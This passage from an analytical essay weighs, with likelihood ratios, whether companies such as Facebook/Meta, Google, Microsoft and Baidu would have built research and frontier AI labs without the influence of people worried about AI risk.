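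Proof that Facebook's own reasons were enough for it to found FAIR would restore the ratio to 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, however large *r* was. Proof that they were not enough, and that Facebook acted only because of DeepMind, would make the ratio 0.2*r* / 0.8*r*, or one quarter. FAIR would then be evidence for the other side, because it would show that a rich company with strong commercial reasons to found a lab still did so only when another lab prompted it.

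The actual record is somewhere in between. By September 2013 Facebook had a deep-learning team, a recruit from Google Brain and a public promise to do general research, probably before its serious talks with DeepMind. Suppose those facts are three times as likely if Facebook's own reasons were enough to found the lab as if those reasons were not enough. With *r* at 0.5, the ratio becomes (3 × 0.8 + 0.1) / (3 × 0.2 + 0.4), or 2.5, where 0.1 and 0.4 are the chances that Facebook founded the lab only because of its rival. Taking the history into account therefore restores a good part of the lost weight. Even with *r* at 0.9, it would raise the ratio from 1.07 to about 2.

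Only the dated events count as evidence here, and someone who thinks Facebook was pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012 should give them less weight. The earlier estimate, an 85 percent chance that Facebook would have started a lab without DeepMind, doesn't count because it already relies on a belief about what large companies do, which is the claim being tested.

### From a research lab to a frontier lab

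A ratio of 2.5 would make FAIR useful evidence that companies start research labs on their own. But the argument's conclusion is about frontier labs, and a company can start a good research lab without ever building the most powerful systems of its time.

In 2013, a student with two graphics cards could train the world's best image-recognition network, so any lab that hired the right people could reach the frontier. By 2022, reaching it took far more equipment. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a language model with 175 billion adjustable parameters on 992 graphics processors. Somebody at Meta had to decide to commit all that equipment to one model. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the training by hand at least 35 times.

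FAIR's way of working did not naturally lead to such decisions. *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a researcher who left in 2021 as saying that people could pitch a project in robotics, vision or speech to their manager "and just do it". William Falcon, who did part of his doctorate there, compared the work to a professor's, with much more computing power and better pay. A lab like that could have published excellent papers for decades without training anything on the scale of OPT.

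Meta's OPT team set out to roughly match the size and performance of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released two years earlier, and largely followed OpenAI's published settings. Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest OPT model did about as well as GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard language tasks. The researchers said they wanted to let others study such a model, because only a few well-funded labs had full access to one. This reason existed only because OpenAI and other labs had already built large models and kept them closed.

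People worried about AI helped found OpenAI, so *r* is much higher for Meta's move into very large language models than for the founding of FAIR. If *r* is about 0.9, the likelihood ratio is about 1.07, and Meta's move is almost no evidence about whether the company would have made it without OpenAI.

Meta's priorities before ChatGPT support the same conclusion. In June 2022, it announced that FAIR would become part of Reality Labs Research, in the division that worked on virtual and augmented reality (Meta, 2022). If Meta had thought it was racing to build the best language model, it would probably have put its AI researchers somewhere else. Goldman reports that the move prompted many of them to leave. But Meta kept the lab's leaders and said its mission would not change, so the move may have affected the research less than it seems.

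FAIR did return to the frontier in February 2023 with Llama, a language model that outside developers could use freely. Goldman also credits FAIR with Llama 2, which came out that July. But according to The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*, LeCun wrote that Meta's separate product group had developed Llama 2, 3 and 4, and that his own part in the first Llama was "very indirect". Kahn also attributed Llama 2 to the product group in January 2024. Either way, LeCun, whose lack of fear makes FAIR an appealing example, had little to do with the models that made Meta a competitor of OpenAI.

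By 2026 Meta's most advanced models no longer came from FAIR. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta Superintelligence Labs produced the company's new model, after Meta spent billions of dollars to staff and equip the division.

Still, FAIR's early independence had some bearing on what Meta did later. The company could respond to ChatGPT within months because it already employed people who knew how to train large models. In 2021, before OPT, its researchers released conventional language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Meta could also afford the equipment. Analysts estimated that it received 150,000 Nvidia H100 processors in 2023, as many as Microsoft, and it had no cloud-computing customers to share them with. With these people and this much money, Meta might well have built a very large language model eventually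 without OpenAI's example, especially as computing became cheaper.

OpenAI may therefore have changed the date more than the outcome, and FAIR's founding in 2013 doesn't help us estimate how much the date changed. It shows that Facebook wanted researchers, but not when Facebook would have let a few of them use a thousand processors for two months.

### What a rival's ambition has to do with fear

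The objection to the argument from FAIR also has a gap, because DeepMind's hope of building AGI could have impressed Zuckerberg even if nobody had feared AI.

In the worked example, *r* should therefore cover only the influence of a rival that would not have existed without the worried people. If there was a 0.5 chance that DeepMind prompted Facebook to start its lab, and a 0.6 chance that DeepMind would not have existed without them, *r* is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The likelihood ratio from the lab's existence alone then rises from 1.5 to about 2. Any influence DeepMind would have had anyway should be counted with Google's, as something Facebook could have reacted to even if nobody had feared AI.

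Others at FAIR shared LeCun's ambition and, like him, showed no fear. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (November 2015), Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni complained that computer scientists had spent decades on narrow problems and neglected the goal of "general-purpose intelligent machines". They proposed to educate a program in a simulated kindergarten, where a simple scripted teacher would set it tasks in plain language and give it a reward of +1 or −1 as it explored a grid of cells containing walls, water and objects. Once it had learned how to learn, its makers would connect it to the internet and to real people. They hoped it could eventually tell a scientist which direction of cancer research was most promising and where to start.

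Mikolov and colleagues wanted users to control the machine's motivation directly, and the reason they gave was that the machine should make itself useful to people. Someone worried about AI might ask for the same control for a different reason.

The roadmap is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because it may not be independent of DeepMind (Galton's problem). DeepMind was famous by 2015, and FAIR's researchers could have borrowed some of their ambition from it. Andrew Ng is a better example. According to History of Data Science, he had dreamed since childhood of building machines that think like people, but had concluded that it was impossible. The single-algorithm theory of intelligence revived the dream in 2006, four years before DeepMind was founded.

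Ambition and worry are harder to separate as motives within DeepMind. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg popularised the term AGI. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* points to a 2011 LessWrong interview in which he talked candidly about AI's risks. He plainly had both motives, and nobody can say which he would have kept without the other.

The usual list of labs also makes fear look more necessary than it was. Habryka and Pace left out FAIR and Google Brain when they named the three leading "AGI labs" in the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes. If a lab has to announce that it is building AGI to be listed, labs from the small community that took AGI seriously early on are more likely to qualify, and that community was also where people worried about AGI. In that case, all three labs had ties to worried people partly because of how Habryka and Pace chose them.

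### Better test cases

A better test than FAIR would be a lab that began before DeepMind could have influenced it, was not known to owe anything to people worried about AI, and then reached the frontier on its own. No lab of the period meets all three conditions, but Google Brain comes close.

| Lab | Start | Possible influence from DeepMind | How it reached the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | 2011 | Very unlikely at the start | Its own research, including work on the transformer |
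| Microsoft's deep-learning work | By 2011 | Very unlikely at the start | Its own research in speech; OpenAI's models for chatbots |
| Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning | January 2013 | Unlikely | Its own research in speech and images; unclear for later models |
| FAIR | December 2013 | Possible | Its own research in vision and translation; OpenAI's example for large language models |

According to *Timeline of Google Brain*, the team started almost three years before Facebook announced FAIR. Google had no famous AGI company to copy when the team started. In 2017, researchers from Google Brain and other parts of Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, OPT and nearly all later language models. So a team not known to have been influenced by the worried people did much of the work that later frontier labs relied on, including the labs those people helped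 found.

However, Google Brain is useful as independent evidence only for its first few years, because from January 2014 it belonged to the same company as DeepMind and the two could influence each other. OpenAI also released a capable chatbot before Google did, even though Google had invented the underlying network. Google Brain is thus good evidence that the science would have advanced without people worried about AI, but weaker evidence that a company would have trained and released very large models as early as OpenAI did.

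Microsoft is a mixed case. As far as anyone has reported, its early speech work owed nothing to people worried about AI, but when chatbots became important, it relied on its partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft had the money and researchers to build such a system itself, and perhaps would have if OpenAI had not been available. Its reliance on OpenAI fits the view that a large company can have a strong research division and still leave the most ambitious project to someone else.

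Baidu was the furthest from the worried people, geographically and socially. It was pursuing Hinton before DeepMind joined the bidding, so it clearly wanted deep learning for its own reasons. Its weakness as a test case is that it was missing when Millicosm's reviewer listed companies whose models had overtaken Google's best in the summer of 2026. The Chinese companies on that list were DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, which would make poor substitutes because they had OpenAI's example to follow by the time they built their language models.

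Choosing labs because they succeeded is also risky. Yahoo and Yandex were also recruiting or watching the field in 2013, and neither is now a leading AI developer. A fairer test would start with every company that had enough money and data in 2012, then count how many founded a lab and how many of those labs became leading developers. Some anthropologists deal with Galton's problem similarly, by sampling societies that are as unrelated as possible. For AI labs, that would mean relying mainly on Google Brain and Baidu, and counting FAIR as only part of an additional case.
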